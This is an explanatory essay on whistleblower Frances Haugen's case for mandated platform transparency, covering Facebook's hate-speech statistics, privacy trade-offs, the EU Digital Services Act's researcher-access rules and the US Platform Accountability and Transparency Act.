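# Frances Haugen's case for mandated transparency and researcher access to platform data

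## What Haugen saw at Facebook and what she wants disclosed

Frances Haugen is an American data scientist and product manager who disclosed tens of thousands of pages of Facebook's internal research to US authorities and the press in 2021. She argues that the law should require large online platforms to open their data to regulators and independent researchers, because otherwise nobody outside a company can check how its software affects users. Facebook, now Meta, disputes much of her account.

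Frances Haugen had worked on ranking algorithms at Google, Pinterest and Yelp before Facebook recruited her in 2019, according to the biography in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Frances Haugen* (2022), the transcript of a talk in Cambridge. At Facebook she led product work on civic misinformation, false claims that bear on elections and public life, and later worked on counter-espionage. After the 2020 election Facebook dissolved Civic Integrity, the team that handled risks to elections, and moved its work to other units. Haugen recalled in Hendrix (2022), *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect*, that she contacted Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter, that same day. She left Facebook in May 2021. The Journal began publishing its stories in September, and in October she identified herself on television and testified in Washington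 and London.

### How the feed chooses, and what is supposed to catch the worst of it

Haugen explained in CBS News' *Whistleblower* that someone who scrolls through Facebook for five minutes might see 100 items out of the thousands the company could show. Software chooses which items appear. Engagement-based ranking puts the items most likely to draw clicks, comments and shares at the top of the feed, and the software estimates those chances from what the user has reacted to before.

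Haugen objects that anger is the easiest reaction to get. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions", and angry comment threads counted like any other interaction. CBS News quoted a 2019 internal report in which European political parties complained that the change had pushed them towards negative messages and more extreme positions. This is the parties' own account rather than a measurement. In CBS News' *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report, "The Facebook Whistleblower"*, Facebook replied that the change favoured conversations between family and friends, and that polarisation in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That may well be right about whole countries, but it does little to answer the narrower claim about which posts rise in a feed.

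Integrity systems are the software and staff that find and limit harmful content or behaviour on a platform. A typical system starts with a classifier, a program trained to recognise a category such as hate speech, which gives each post a score. According to Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Facebook deletes a post automatically only when the software's confidence is very high. When confidence is lower, Facebook may show the post to fewer people, stop recommending the group that hosts it, or send the post to a human reviewer. Facebook also uses reports from users. According to its *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020), reviewers see the most urgent cases first, judged by how fast a post is spreading, how severe the harm would be and how likely the post is to break the rules.

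Haugen says Facebook itself has conceded that engagement-based ranking is dangerous unless software removes the bad content. She adds that engineers have to rebuild this software for each language. She told the Cambridge audience that American English had about 160 such systems, while some languages that Facebook described as supported had four or five. By her account, users in much of the world therefore get the ranking with very little of the filtering.

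### The argument she put to the Senate

In *Statement of Frances Haugen*, her written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Haugen (2021) says that only Facebook knows how it fills each person's feed. Even the Oversight Board, which Facebook created to review its content decisions, is "as blind as the public". She compares regulators to a transport department that can watch cars drive down the highway but cannot ride in one, crash-test one or know that seat belts could exist.

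She also describes a conflict of interest. Facebook earns more when people stay longer, and she says that when it had to choose between growth and safety, it consistently chose growth. Rev's hearing transcript, *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies* (2021), contains her most specific example. In April 2020, she said, staff offered chief executive Mark Zuckerberg a list of "soft interventions", changes that make posts spread less without removing them. One was to drop "downstream MSI", a term in the ranking formula that internal research had tied to hate speech and misinformation. She said he declined, even for countries at risk of violence, if the change would lower the overall MSI figure. She did not know why. She and Horwitz guessed that staff bonuses depended on the figure, but she told the senators that this was only their interpretation.

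Haugen reasons that a company's word isn't enough when only the company can see its own conduct and it profits from one version of events. Her "starting point" is therefore "full access to data for research not directed by Facebook". Rules on consumer harm, competition or algorithms come afterwards, because regulators can't write specific remedies for problems whose causes they can't see. In the same hearing she also asked for a dedicated oversight agency and a change to Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, so that it would no longer cover a company's own ranking decisions.

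Haugen persuades largely through two comparisons. When tobacco companies claimed that filtered cigarettes were safer, scientists could test and refute the claim themselves. In *Opening Statement to Senate Committee on Commerce, Science & Transportation*, the version she read aloud, Haugen (2021) pointed out that any researcher can download Google's search results and publish what they show.

The cigarette comparison holds up well. A laboratory can buy the cigarettes that everyone else smokes, but Facebook has no single feed that everyone sees, and a researcher who opens test accounts learns only what those accounts receive. The Google comparison is weaker. Outsiders can collect the results for queries they choose, but this doesn't show them which queries real people typed or what those people clicked on. Most of the data Haugen wants from Facebook would show who saw what and how often, so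 she is asking for more than outsiders can get from Google.

Facebook rejected the premise about incentives, telling CBS News that hateful content is bad for advertisers and therefore for its business. Cathey (2021), in *Whistleblower Frances Haugen calls Facebook danger to children and democracy*, reported that the company responded to the hearing by saying Haugen had worked there for less than two years, had no direct reports, had never attended a decision meeting with top executives, and had said more than six times that she did not work on the subject in question. These are fair reasons to discount her reading of executives' motives. They are much weaker reasons to doubt figures that Facebook's own staff wrote down, and arguably no reason to reject a proposal designed so that nobody has to take her word or Facebook's. The company did agree with Haugen that it was time for Congress to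 write new rules for the internet.

A conflict of interest, though, is only a reason to check someone's account. To show that the account is false, Haugen needs cases where Facebook's published figures misled readers.

### 97 per cent and 3 to 5 per cent

Haugen's best-known example is Facebook's 97% figure for hate speech, which many people took for the share of hate speech that the company caught. When the Joint Committee on the draft Online Safety Bill asked her about it in London on 25 October 2021, she explained that 97% was the share of *removed* posts that software found before any user reported them (*Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill*, 2021). People want to know what share of *all* hate speech Facebook removes, and the number she had seen for that was 3–5%.

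Both can be true. Suppose users publish 1,000,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 40,000 of them. Software found 38,800 of those before any user reported them, and users reported the other 1,200.

- Share of removals that software found first: 38,800 ÷ 40,000 = 97%
- Share of hateful posts that Facebook removed: 40,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 4%

Software's share of removals can also rise while the share of hateful posts removed falls. If, in the same invented example, Facebook made reporting more tedious and removals after user reports fell from 1,200 to 400, software's share would rise to 99%, while the share of hateful posts removed would fall from 4% to 3.9%. Something like this seems to have happened. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carries the opening of a Wall Street Journal report on the documents, says that Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on hate-speech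 complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, which inflated the software's apparent success in its public statistics.

The 3–5% figure also needs care. In the Journal's account, employees were estimating the share of *views* of hate speech that came from posts the systems removed, not the share of posts. The invented case counts posts, and the two measures could differ a lot if a few posts get most of the views. CBS News quotes staff as estimating that "we may action as little as 3-5% of hate", while a document in its *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, on Haugen's filings to the US securities regulator, says Facebook deletes less than 5% of the hate speech people post, and calls even that optimistic. A senior engineer estimated in 2019 that the figure was 2% of views. All of these are low single digits, far below 97% whether one counts posts or views. However, they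 are estimates that depend on a total nobody has counted, and a deletion figure leaves out posts that Facebook left up but showed to fewer people.

Facebook's reply centers on that last omission. Rosen, the company's vice president of integrity, did not dispute Haugen's reading of the 97%. He wrote that the rate had risen from 23.6% when reporting began, that it measures how well software finds content before users do, and that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He objected to judging the company by removals at all. Facebook sets a high bar for automatic deletion because with a lower one it would also delete posts by people who describe or condemn the abuse they have suffered. He preferred to measure prevalence, the share of views that are views of hate speech. Prevalence was about 0.05%, or 5 views in every 10,000, and had fallen by almost half in three quarters. He also pointed to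 an audit by the accounting firm EY. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021* (Rosen, 2021) said the audit would cover the last quarter of that year, with results due in spring 2022.

Prevalence is the better number because it measures what people see, and nobody can improve it by discouraging complaints. Haugen doubted it because Facebook's software is poor at recognising hate speech. How much that matters depends on whether software or people judge the views that go into the figure. Why prevalence fell by nearly half seems a more important question. If removals dealt with only 3–5% of hateful views, most of the fall must have come from something else, perhaps from showing doubtful posts to fewer people or from changes in what users wrote. Rosen credited a significant part of it to improved AI systems, but an outsider with only the published figures cannot test that.

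A small percentage of a very large number can still be large. In November 2020, when prevalence was about twice as high, the Anti-Defamation League, a US civil rights group, calculated that it could mean 10 billion views of hate speech a week (Fortune, 2020). Facebook replied that the figure should not be used to make assumptions about the average user's experience. The League also asked for data on how hate speech affected particular communities, such as Muslims, Black people and Jews (Abril, 2020). Haugen made similar proposals in London.

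### What she asked Parliament to require

At the Joint Committee on the draft Online Safety Bill, Lord Clement-Jones asked Haugen what transparency about an algorithm would mean in practice, and whether a regulator should look at the code or its output. Haugen chose the output. She said that understanding the algorithm means understanding how different populations experience it, and most of the disclosures she told the committee she wanted are ways of finding that out.

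The broadest disclosure she wants is a firehose, a continuous feed of a platform's public or widely seen posts that outsiders can analyse. Her model was Twitter, which by her account released about 10% of public tweets this way, and researchers used them to uncover covert influence networks. Facebook's version would carry every item seen by more than a set number of people. It would also show whether the item came through a group and which one, where it tended to appear in people's feeds, and which groups saw it most. She wanted 10,000 researchers, not just Facebook's staff, looking for such networks. She also said that Twitter "behaves better" because it knows people are watching, but she offered no evidence beyond her experience of the industry.

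She next asked for the results of product experiments, which Facebook constantly runs in parallel, and in large numbers, on small groups of its users. She thought the company would not have to reveal what each experiment tested, because the results alone would show a pattern. If Facebook repeatedly accepts 5% or 10% more misinformation to avoid losing 1% of sessions, a long enough list of results would reveal that trade-off. This works only if the published results include measures of harm as well as growth, and a company that chose its own harm measures would have some room to make its results look better.

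Haugen thought Facebook should have to publish its internal research after a year, which she considered ample time for such a profitable company to fix the problems the research had found. Her example was XCheck, a programme that let some 5 million prominent users skip the ordinary safety systems. She said Facebook had lied about it to its own Oversight Board. Darren Jones, a member of the committee, asked what would happen if Facebook simply stopped studying harm. Haugen was "extremely worried" about that, and in 2022 she told the Cambridge audience that the company had responded to her leak by restricting safety research to its safety staff. She suggested placing public-interest researchers inside the company for a couple of years at a time, free to ask their own questions. The one-year rule alone would not answer Jones's objection, because it would not require Facebook to do any research.

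Haugen also wants Facebook to be required to list which integrity systems exist in which languages, and how well each performs. This is probably the easiest item on her list to provide, and it would be useful even where it showed that no system existed. She said Facebook had told a government source, when asked about teenagers and self-harm posts, that it did not track such content. With a public list, anyone could have spotted the missing classifier and asked for one. She suspected that even British English got worse protection than American English.

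For the systems that do exist, Haugen wanted Facebook to publish sample posts at different classifier scores. Suppose a terrorism classifier scores posts from 0 to 1 and Facebook deletes everything above 0.9. If it published a few hundred posts scored near 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in each language, people who read that language could judge them and work out how often the software errs at each level. Haugen had seen a case in which the software labelled 76% of *counter*-terrorism content as terrorism, in what she believed was an Arabic dialect. Samples might also help people evade the filter. She answered that bad actors have already probed its limits and only "good actors" remain ignorant of them. That is plausible for governments and organised networks but less so for ordinary abusers, who might learn something from the samples.

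Haugen pressed hardest for segmented analysis, which she wants required in every risk assessment. This means reporting exposure to harm separately for many groups of users, since an average can hide the worst cases. She asked the committee to imagine the United States divided into 600 communities according to the pages and groups people interact with, and said that 4% of these communities were receiving 80% of the Covid misinformation. If the communities are equal in size, each of the 24 most exposed receives about 3.3% of the total, 96 times the roughly 0.035% that each of the other 576 receives.

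Facebook's headline prevalence figure is an average, so it can be accurate and still not match what almost anyone sees. For illustration, if views of hate speech were as concentrated as those of the Covid misinformation, and everyone looked at the same number of posts, an overall prevalence of 5 views in 10,000 would mean 100 in 10,000 for the worst-hit 4% of people and about 1 in 10,000 for everybody else.

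Haugen's numbers need checking. In Cambridge she said that 4% of the *population* received the 80%, which is the same as 4% of the segments only if the segments are equal in size. She also said that the analysis was practical, explaining that she had founded the segmentation project at Facebook and that other teams had since used it for Covid misinformation.

### The privacy objection

Haugen says Facebook routinely answers requests like these by saying that privacy forbids disclosure. She told the Senate that this is "not true", and in London she called the choice between transparency and privacy a false one. She is clearly right about much of her list, since a table of classifiers by language contains no personal data and experiment results need contain only totals.

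Privacy is harder to protect in the firehose. Haugen's safeguard is an audience threshold. Once enough people have seen a post, it no longer counts as private, even if it appeared in a private group. She asked the Joint Committee on the draft Online Safety Bill whether the threshold should be 10,000 people or perhaps 25,000, and did not settle on a number. She also raised the strongest counter-example herself, someone who posts in a large, sensitive group and has not yet come out to family or friends. She replied that such a person is already unsafe, because nobody knows who the 25,000 readers are or what they might do, and that a false sense of security makes things worse.

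That shows the post is not secret, and it is good advice to the person posting, but it may not justify republishing the post. The 25,000 strangers in a support group are a different audience from an employer or relative who might one day search an archive. The person posting also doesn't control how many people see the post, since Facebook's ranking can push it past the threshold after it is written. And the threshold would exclude a self-harm group with 800 members from the feed, however dangerous the group was.

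Haugen proposed that Facebook identify user segments by number instead of description. It would publish results for cluster 417, for example, without stating that the cluster consists of white women aged 35 to 40 in the South. This protects individuals fairly well at the scale she described, because 600 equal clusters of the US population would hold about 550,000 people each. It protects groups less well, because anyone who learns which pages define cluster 417 can work out which group it represents. They can then connect a statistic about misinformation to a congregation or an ethnic minority.

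Breaking the data into smaller groups can expose individuals. For example, a platform might publish weekly counts of how many people in each small cluster saw self-harm posts. If one cluster's count drops from 41 to 40 in a week when one known member left and nothing else changed, anyone who knows about the departure can tell that this person had seen those posts. The usual defences are to suppress small counts, add random noise, or show the detailed tables only to approved researchers under supervision. Suppression and noise lose information about small groups with extreme exposure, which are the groups Haugen wants to examine. Supervised access avoids some of that loss, but somebody has to decide who gets approved and for what.

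## The European Union's Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a national regulator decides which researchers get approved and what data they may see. The EU agreed this law on online platforms in April 2022, five months after Haugen urged the European Parliament to make it strong. The heaviest duties fall on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, a tenth of the population. Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, counted some 25 of these in a September 2026 talk, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

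### What she told the European Parliament

Haugen appeared before five European Parliament committees on 8 November 2021. Rogal (2021), in *EU's Digital Services Act has potential to be a global gold standard*, reported that she thought the draft could become such a standard if the law was strong and firmly enforced. She praised it for addressing the risks of a platform's business model rather than particular opinions. According to the European Parliament's *Frances Haugen to MEPs*, she also warned about possible loopholes for media organisations and trade secrets. The trade secrets loophole could have removed most of the law's transparency, because a company can call its ranking formula, classifiers and experiments trade secrets.

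Dita Charanzová, a Czech member of the Parliament, pointed out that under the draft, Facebook itself would still have to reduce the risks it created, and asked whether that was a good idea. Haugen responded by extending her argument about Facebook's incentives to its auditors. If Facebook pays them, she said, they will probably be less thorough "because they want to get hired again".

Haugen was more optimistic once the EU had agreed on the law. In *Europe Is Making Social Media Better Without Curtailing Free Speech*, published in the New York Times in April 2022, she welcomed oversight of how platforms design their systems rather than rulings on which speech is good or bad. She argued that this would also be fairer to people whose languages the content filters barely cover. She was most excited about independent research, which she expected to involve thousands of people from outside the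 companies. "The era of 'just trust us' is over," she wrote, but added that implementing the law would matter as much as passing it.

### Risk assessments and audits

Article 34 requires each very large platform to assess the "systemic risks" that come from its design, its algorithms or the way people use it, both every year and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), as published by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), lists harm to free expression, privacy and the rights of the child among them. Article 35 requires the platform to reduce the risks it finds. PPC Land's *Systemic risk* distinguishes a single illegal post, which moderators handle, from the systemic risk that recommendation software, advertising and page design will combine to spread such posts widely.

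The Digital Services Act comes close to the oversight Haugen wanted. If a company learned that one term in its ranking formula was spreading hate speech, as she says Facebook did in 2020, it would now be expected under EU law to assess that risk and act on it. But the company writes the assessment itself. Under Article 34 it must consider how severe and probable each risk is, but the article doesn't prescribe segmented analysis, so the company can still report only averages.

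Haugen's warning about auditors went largely unheeded. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to undergo an independent audit at least once a year "at their own expense". The audit firm can't take a fee that depends on the result or sell the company related services in the 12 months before or after the audit. It also can't audit the same company for more than 10 years in a row.

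The ban on result-based fees stops a company from paying for a favorable report. It does much less about the softer pressure Haugen described, because an auditor hired every year for a decade depends on the company to renew its contract nine times. If a regulator chose the auditor and billed the company, that pressure would mostly disappear.

Auditors must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the company has one month to set out what it will do. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures it has taken. The audits are still an improvement on the one Facebook commissioned from EY in 2021, because the law now sets their scope, which includes the duty to give researchers data. Haugen's prediction can therefore be tested by comparing what auditors wrote about a platform's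 researcher access with what regulators later found.

### Who gets data under Article 40

Regulators have the widest access. The European Commission (the EU's executive) and the regulator of the country where a platform has its EU base can demand any data they need to check compliance. Under Article 40, as published by Prighter, they can also make the company explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of its algorithms. In London, Haugen had told Lord Clement-Jones to look at an algorithm's output before its code, and EU regulators can ask about both.

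Under Article 40(12), researchers who want public data apply directly to the platform. They may work for a non-profit body instead of a university, and the platform must give them whatever is publicly accessible in its interface, in real time where technically possible. This is the law's closest equivalent to Haugen's firehose, but it does not use her audience threshold, so posts in private groups are excluded no matter how many people have seen them.

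Under Article 40(4), a vetted researcher, one whom a regulator has approved, can receive non-public data for a stated project. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the detailed rules for this access, gives examples of what researchers may request, including records of what individual users saw, results of product experiments, and logs of changes to moderation systems. These examples cover much of what Haugen asked for in London. However, she wanted companies to publish a good deal of it for everyone, while Article 40(4) gives access to particular academics for one project at a time.

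Researchers also find it hard to ask for data without knowing what exists. Platforms must therefore publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Bruns reports that Weller called these underdeveloped and highly superficial.

### One request, from application to data

Suppose a team at a Dutch university wants to know whether a small share of teenagers on Instagram see most of its self-harm content. The team can't learn this from public posts because they don't show who saw them. It asks for a random sample of 100,000 EU accounts of users aged 13 to 17, without names, and for the number of self-harm posts each account saw every week for a year. It needs counts for individual accounts because an average wouldn't show whether a few accounts saw most of the posts.

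The team applies through the Commission's online portal. It can send the application to the Dutch regulator for a first assessment or directly to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. Coimisiún na Meán makes the decision in either case because Instagram's owner, Meta, has its EU base in Ireland. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages researchers in the EU to start with their own national regulator because the Irish regulator expects so many applications.

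The researchers must show that they:

- belong to a research organisation
- are independent of commercial interests
- have disclosed their funding
- can keep the data secure and confidential
- need these data, for this period, and no more than the purpose justifies
- are studying systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them
- will publish their results free of charge

Because the records concern minors and self-harm, the team should also expect to write a data protection impact assessment, a formal study of the risks to the people in the data. The team would probably have to work hardest on the fifth condition, explaining why it needs 100,000 accounts rather than 10,000 and why it needs a whole year of data.

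If the Irish regulator approves, it sends Meta a "reasoned request" that sets when and how Meta must provide the data. Meta could transmit the data to the university, but for material this sensitive the regulator would more likely choose a secure processing environment, a computer system where researchers can analyse the data but not take them away. The system's operator must log who does what and provide enough computing power for the study. Meta must also supply the documentation needed to understand the data, and it can't forbid standard analytical tools unless the request allows that.

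Meta can ask the regulator to amend the request on two grounds. One is that it doesn't have the data. Haugen said Facebook once gave this answer to a question about teenagers and self-harm posts. The regulator can check whether Meta has the data, but Article 40 only gives researchers access to data that already exist and doesn't require a company to start measuring. The team could instead ask for the posts each teenager saw and label them itself, but that would be much more intrusive. Darren Jones's worry in London that a company could stop studying harm also applies here.

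Meta's other ground for objecting is that access would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or in the protection of confidential information, "in particular trade secrets". The exception Haugen warned about therefore survived in a narrower form. Meta must propose an alternative, such as broad bands in place of exact classifier scores. The regulator then weighs how likely and how serious the harm is, and whether the secure environment already prevents it. The European Commission adds that commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusal and should instead change the means of access. A company can cite trade secrets to negotiate the method, and sometimes to offer substitute data, but the regulator makes the final decision unless a court intervenes.

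| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The Irish regulator decides on the application | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons |
| Meta asks for an amendment | 15 days |
| The regulator decides on the amendment | 15 days |
| Meta, if it disagrees, asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides appoint a mediator and begin | 20 working days from Meta's request |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days |

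The regulator can decline mediation, and Meta pays for it if it goes ahead. If Meta uses every step and everyone meets their deadlines, the process takes about 33 weeks, plus whatever time the regulator allows Meta to deliver the data. A comparison with TikTok would need a separate application.

### No approvals by September 2026

Researchers could first apply for data access on 28 October 2025. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said at the time that nobody had yet obtained data (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In mid-September, Weller told an audience that regulators had still not approved any applications.

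Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one refusal in some detail in *If at first you don't succeed*. Their team applied on the first day for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 for failing five of the seven conditions. Among other things, the regulator found that the team had not adequately justified the data and time frames or shown that it could keep the data secure. The team also failed to prove that its members were university researchers, because their documents weren't in English or Irish, the languages the regulator accepts.

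Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, and they had used similar data plans in successful grant applications. Even so, Goanta and Iamnitchi put much of the blame on themselves, for applying before regulators had issued guidance and for treating a legal procedure like a grant proposal. They now think a university needs to involve its lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the beginning. They also defend strict safeguards because the data are so sensitive.

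The Irish regulator issued its guidance only in February 2026, so 49 applications and one published refusal are too little evidence to call the scheme a failure.

 

Almost eleven months after applications opened, no outsider had received a dataset under Article 40(4) to check what a platform says about itself. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that even approved researchers couldn't share such data outside their team, so other scientists would struggle to verify what they published.

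### The fine against X and the cases against Meta and TikTok

The public-data route has been open since 2023, and the Commission has enforced it. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, of which €40 million was for obstructing researchers. Marsh and Seiling (2026) examined the decision in detail in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. Both work for projects that campaign for or support data access, but the facts they report come from the Commission's investigation.

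For the first five months, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024, it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees worked on them, all part-time. X sometimes asked an applicant for more information on one point, then rejected the application on another. It also forbade scraping, the automatic collection of posts from its pages.

The Commission told X to give eligible researchers free access to its data, to stop rejecting them for lacking an institutional affiliation or living outside the EU, and to let them scrape the platform. X had until mid-April 2026 to submit an action plan. The Commission's interpretation of the Act should also help researchers studying other platforms, since the same article binds those platforms.

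Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published the decision in January 2026 and called it a secret censorship decision. That description doesn't fit the part about data access. Marsh and Seiling note that the dispute concerned public posts, which X already sold to anyone willing to pay $5,000 or more a month.

The cases against Meta and TikTok are at an earlier stage. The Commission announced preliminary findings against both on 24 October 2025 in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). It suspected that burdensome procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). Meta disagreed that it had broken the law, according to RTÉ's *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules*. If the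 Commission confirms its findings, it could fine each company up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In May 2026 the Commission's summary of its enforcement on public data listed only two results, the X fine and commitments from the shopping site AliExpress, alongside several open proceedings.

Haugen was disappointed by June 2026, when El País published Pascual's interview with her, *Frances Haugen* (2026). She said Elon Musk had dismissed X's safety staff without consequences and other companies had followed his example. She thought the public might be worse off than when she leaked the documents, and that "we have not fully used the powers" of tools like the DSA. The X case supports her criticism on speed, because more than two years passed between the start of the duty and the fine. Her criticism is weaker if she meant vetted access, which had existed for barely seven months.

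### Critics who wanted more than access

Some critics had argued from the start that access to data was too modest a goal. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, agreed with much of Haugen's testimony but argued in *Platform Regulation* (2021) that people had known about the harms for long enough, and that researchers' access would not by itself make platforms fix anything. EDRi wanted to phase out advertising based on personal data, require interoperability so that users of rival networks could stay in touch, and let users choose recommendation software from outside the platform. Haugen had dismissed the last two ideas, partly because she doubted that a user could get a post deleted once it had spread across several networks. EDRi replied that anyone can already copy or screenshot a post.

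Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, criticized the law in *Haugen exposed EU's unwillingness to take back digital control* (2021), calling its risk-based approach "naïve at best". He considered recommendation algorithms nearly impossible to audit and did not believe companies would voluntarily make changes that cost them money. He therefore argued that users should be able to switch the algorithms off or replace them.

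Haugen has a good answer to the point about auditing. The hypothetical self-harm study measures what teenagers saw, which doesn't require understanding the ranking formula. EDRi's objection is harder to answer because, by her own account, the company had the evidence in April 2020 and kept the ranking term anyway. Under the DSA, evidence changes a platform only if the Commission acts on it. But a choice of feeds would do little for a teenager who never changes the default, and someone would still need data to find out whether the alternatives were safer.

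The UK, where Haugen made many of the same requests, has not yet built its own researcher access scheme. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created powers to set one up for online safety research, but Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, writes that decisions on governance, funding and technical design are still outstanding. A publicly funded taskforce, whose report she led, recommends developing three routes together: scraping, eventually with a legal safe harbour for researchers who do it in good faith; data donated by users; and an independent statutory body that would give researchers access to data the platforms hold.

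## The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in the United States

No US law gives researchers a right to platform data comparable to Article 40. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA), a Senate bill, would create one by requiring large platforms to share data with approved researchers and to make some of it public. Senators have introduced versions since 2021, but Congress has passed none. Supporters of the bill say voluntary sharing has failed, and they can cite many recent examples.

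### What researchers lost

Social Science One was a partnership through which Facebook gave academics data on the links its users saw and shared. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the data left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings its software couldn't detect. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, had noticed that the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published. Academics who thought their data covered all American users had been studying the more politically engaged half, and they had to recheck or redo their work.

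A month earlier, Facebook had disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson and her colleagues at New York University. The team's volunteers used a browser extension that copied the political adverts shown to them, and Facebook said this endangered users' privacy. The team also lost access to Facebook's advertising data and to CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned tool that showed which public posts were spreading. As a result, its studies of political adverts and misinformation stalled.

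Haugen had cited Twitter as a platform that behaves better because outsiders are watching. In 2023, under Elon Musk, the company ended free access for researchers. A survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research later found that researchers had cancelled, paused or changed more than 100 studies. Meta then closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. Its replacement includes some data that CrowdTangle lacked, such as view counts, but only academic and non-profit researchers can apply for access, which excludes most newsrooms.

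### From a professor's draft to S. 3292

Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who co-founded Social Science One, published a draft law in October 2021 that would make such access compulsory. Senators released a discussion draft that December, which Edelson called "a truly comprehensive platform transparency proposal" (TechYes, 2021). The senators formally introduced the bill in December 2022, two weeks before that Congress ended. They reintroduced it in June 2023 with only minor changes, according to Perrino's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate* (2023).

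Democrat Chris Coons and Republican Bill Cassidy introduced the current bill, S. 3292, on 1 December 2025. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, 2025). By late August 2026, PRIA's bill-tracking page, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, listed a third sponsor but no votes. That month the committee unanimously sent a different bill, on children's online safety, to the full Senate (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). S. 3292 will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

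| | 2021 draft | 2023 text | S. 3292 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest platform covered | 25 million monthly users | 50 million in the US | 50 million in the US |
| Who can apply for data | University researchers | University and non-profit researchers | University and non-profit researchers |
| If a platform refuses | It loses Section 230 protection | FTC penalties or a lawsuit by the researcher | FTC enforcement |

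Under the 2021 version, a platform that withheld one dataset would have lost its Section 230 protection from lawsuits over anything its users posted, even if the posts had nothing to do with the research. The 2023 version drops this penalty and relies on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, for enforcement. Neither version includes the narrower change to Section 230 that Haugen had asked for.

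### One application, two agencies

The U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2023) details the procedure, and PRIA lists the same main features for S. 3292. Suppose an American university team wants the data on teenagers and self-harm posts that the hypothetical Dutch team requested. The team first needs approval or an exemption from an ethics board. It then applies to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research. The NSF judges the project's scientific merit and decides, in consultation with the FTC, which data the project needs.

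Instagram must be able to provide the data without undue burden, and the team must have no other way to get them. The team can't get direct messages, biometric data or precise locations. The FTC sets the privacy and security rules, which can include a secure environment and a log of every keystroke. Police and intelligence staff can't apply, and neither can researchers who work only for a foreign university.

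Meta could appeal to the two agencies on the grounds that it can't provide the data, that access would endanger security or users' privacy, or that the safeguards are too weak. It couldn't appeal to protect trade secrets, but the FTC would check the team's analysis for trade secrets and personal information before publication. A researcher in Europe may have to argue about trade secrets before seeing any data, while an American would see the data first and might then have to cut a finding.

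The 2023 text also eases the verification problem that Goanta and Iamnitchi raised in Europe. Even if the FTC makes a team delete its data, the team can keep enough information for other scientists to recreate the study with the agencies' approval.

If Meta withheld data, the team could sue for it or ask the FTC to act. The FTC could seek the penalties for unfair or deceptive practices, which in 2025 had a maximum of about $53,000 per violation. Unless a court counted a great many violations, that would be trivial for Meta compared with the 6% of worldwide turnover it risks under the DSA.

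I would worry more about the NSF.

 

Nobody can challenge the NSF's decision on an application in court, and PATA sets no deadline for that decision. The bill forbids the agencies to reject researchers for their political affiliation, but not for their choice of topic. In April 2025 the NSF cancelled grants for research on misinformation, so researchers hoping to study it through PATA would have reason to doubt that they would be approved.

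### What everyone could see

The bill's public disclosures come closer to Haugen's firehose than the DSA does, because anyone could use them. Platforms would keep a searchable archive, updated within 24 hours, of widely seen posts and posts from major accounts. A post would need at least 10,000 viewers to count as widely seen, and a major account would need at least 25,000 followers or monthly viewers. Haugen had suggested the same two numbers in London, though she meant both as thresholds for posts.

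The 2023 text also requires that the author have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the post, a condition she left out. Someone who comes out in a large private support group would therefore have a good argument for keeping the post out of the archive, however many people saw it.

Platforms would also have to publish representative samples of public posts, including one weighted by views, which would let outsiders check a prevalence figure. If 0.05% of views of public posts are views of hate speech, researchers who label a random sample of 100,000 views should find about 50 such views.

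- Expected number of hateful views: 100,000 × 0.0005 = 50
- Typical random error: √50 ≈ 7
- Likely range (95%): about 36 to 64 views, or 0.036% to 0.064%

Researchers could use a sample of that size to confirm that prevalence had halved from 0.1%. The sample would provide no information about private groups, and people would still disagree about which posts are hateful.

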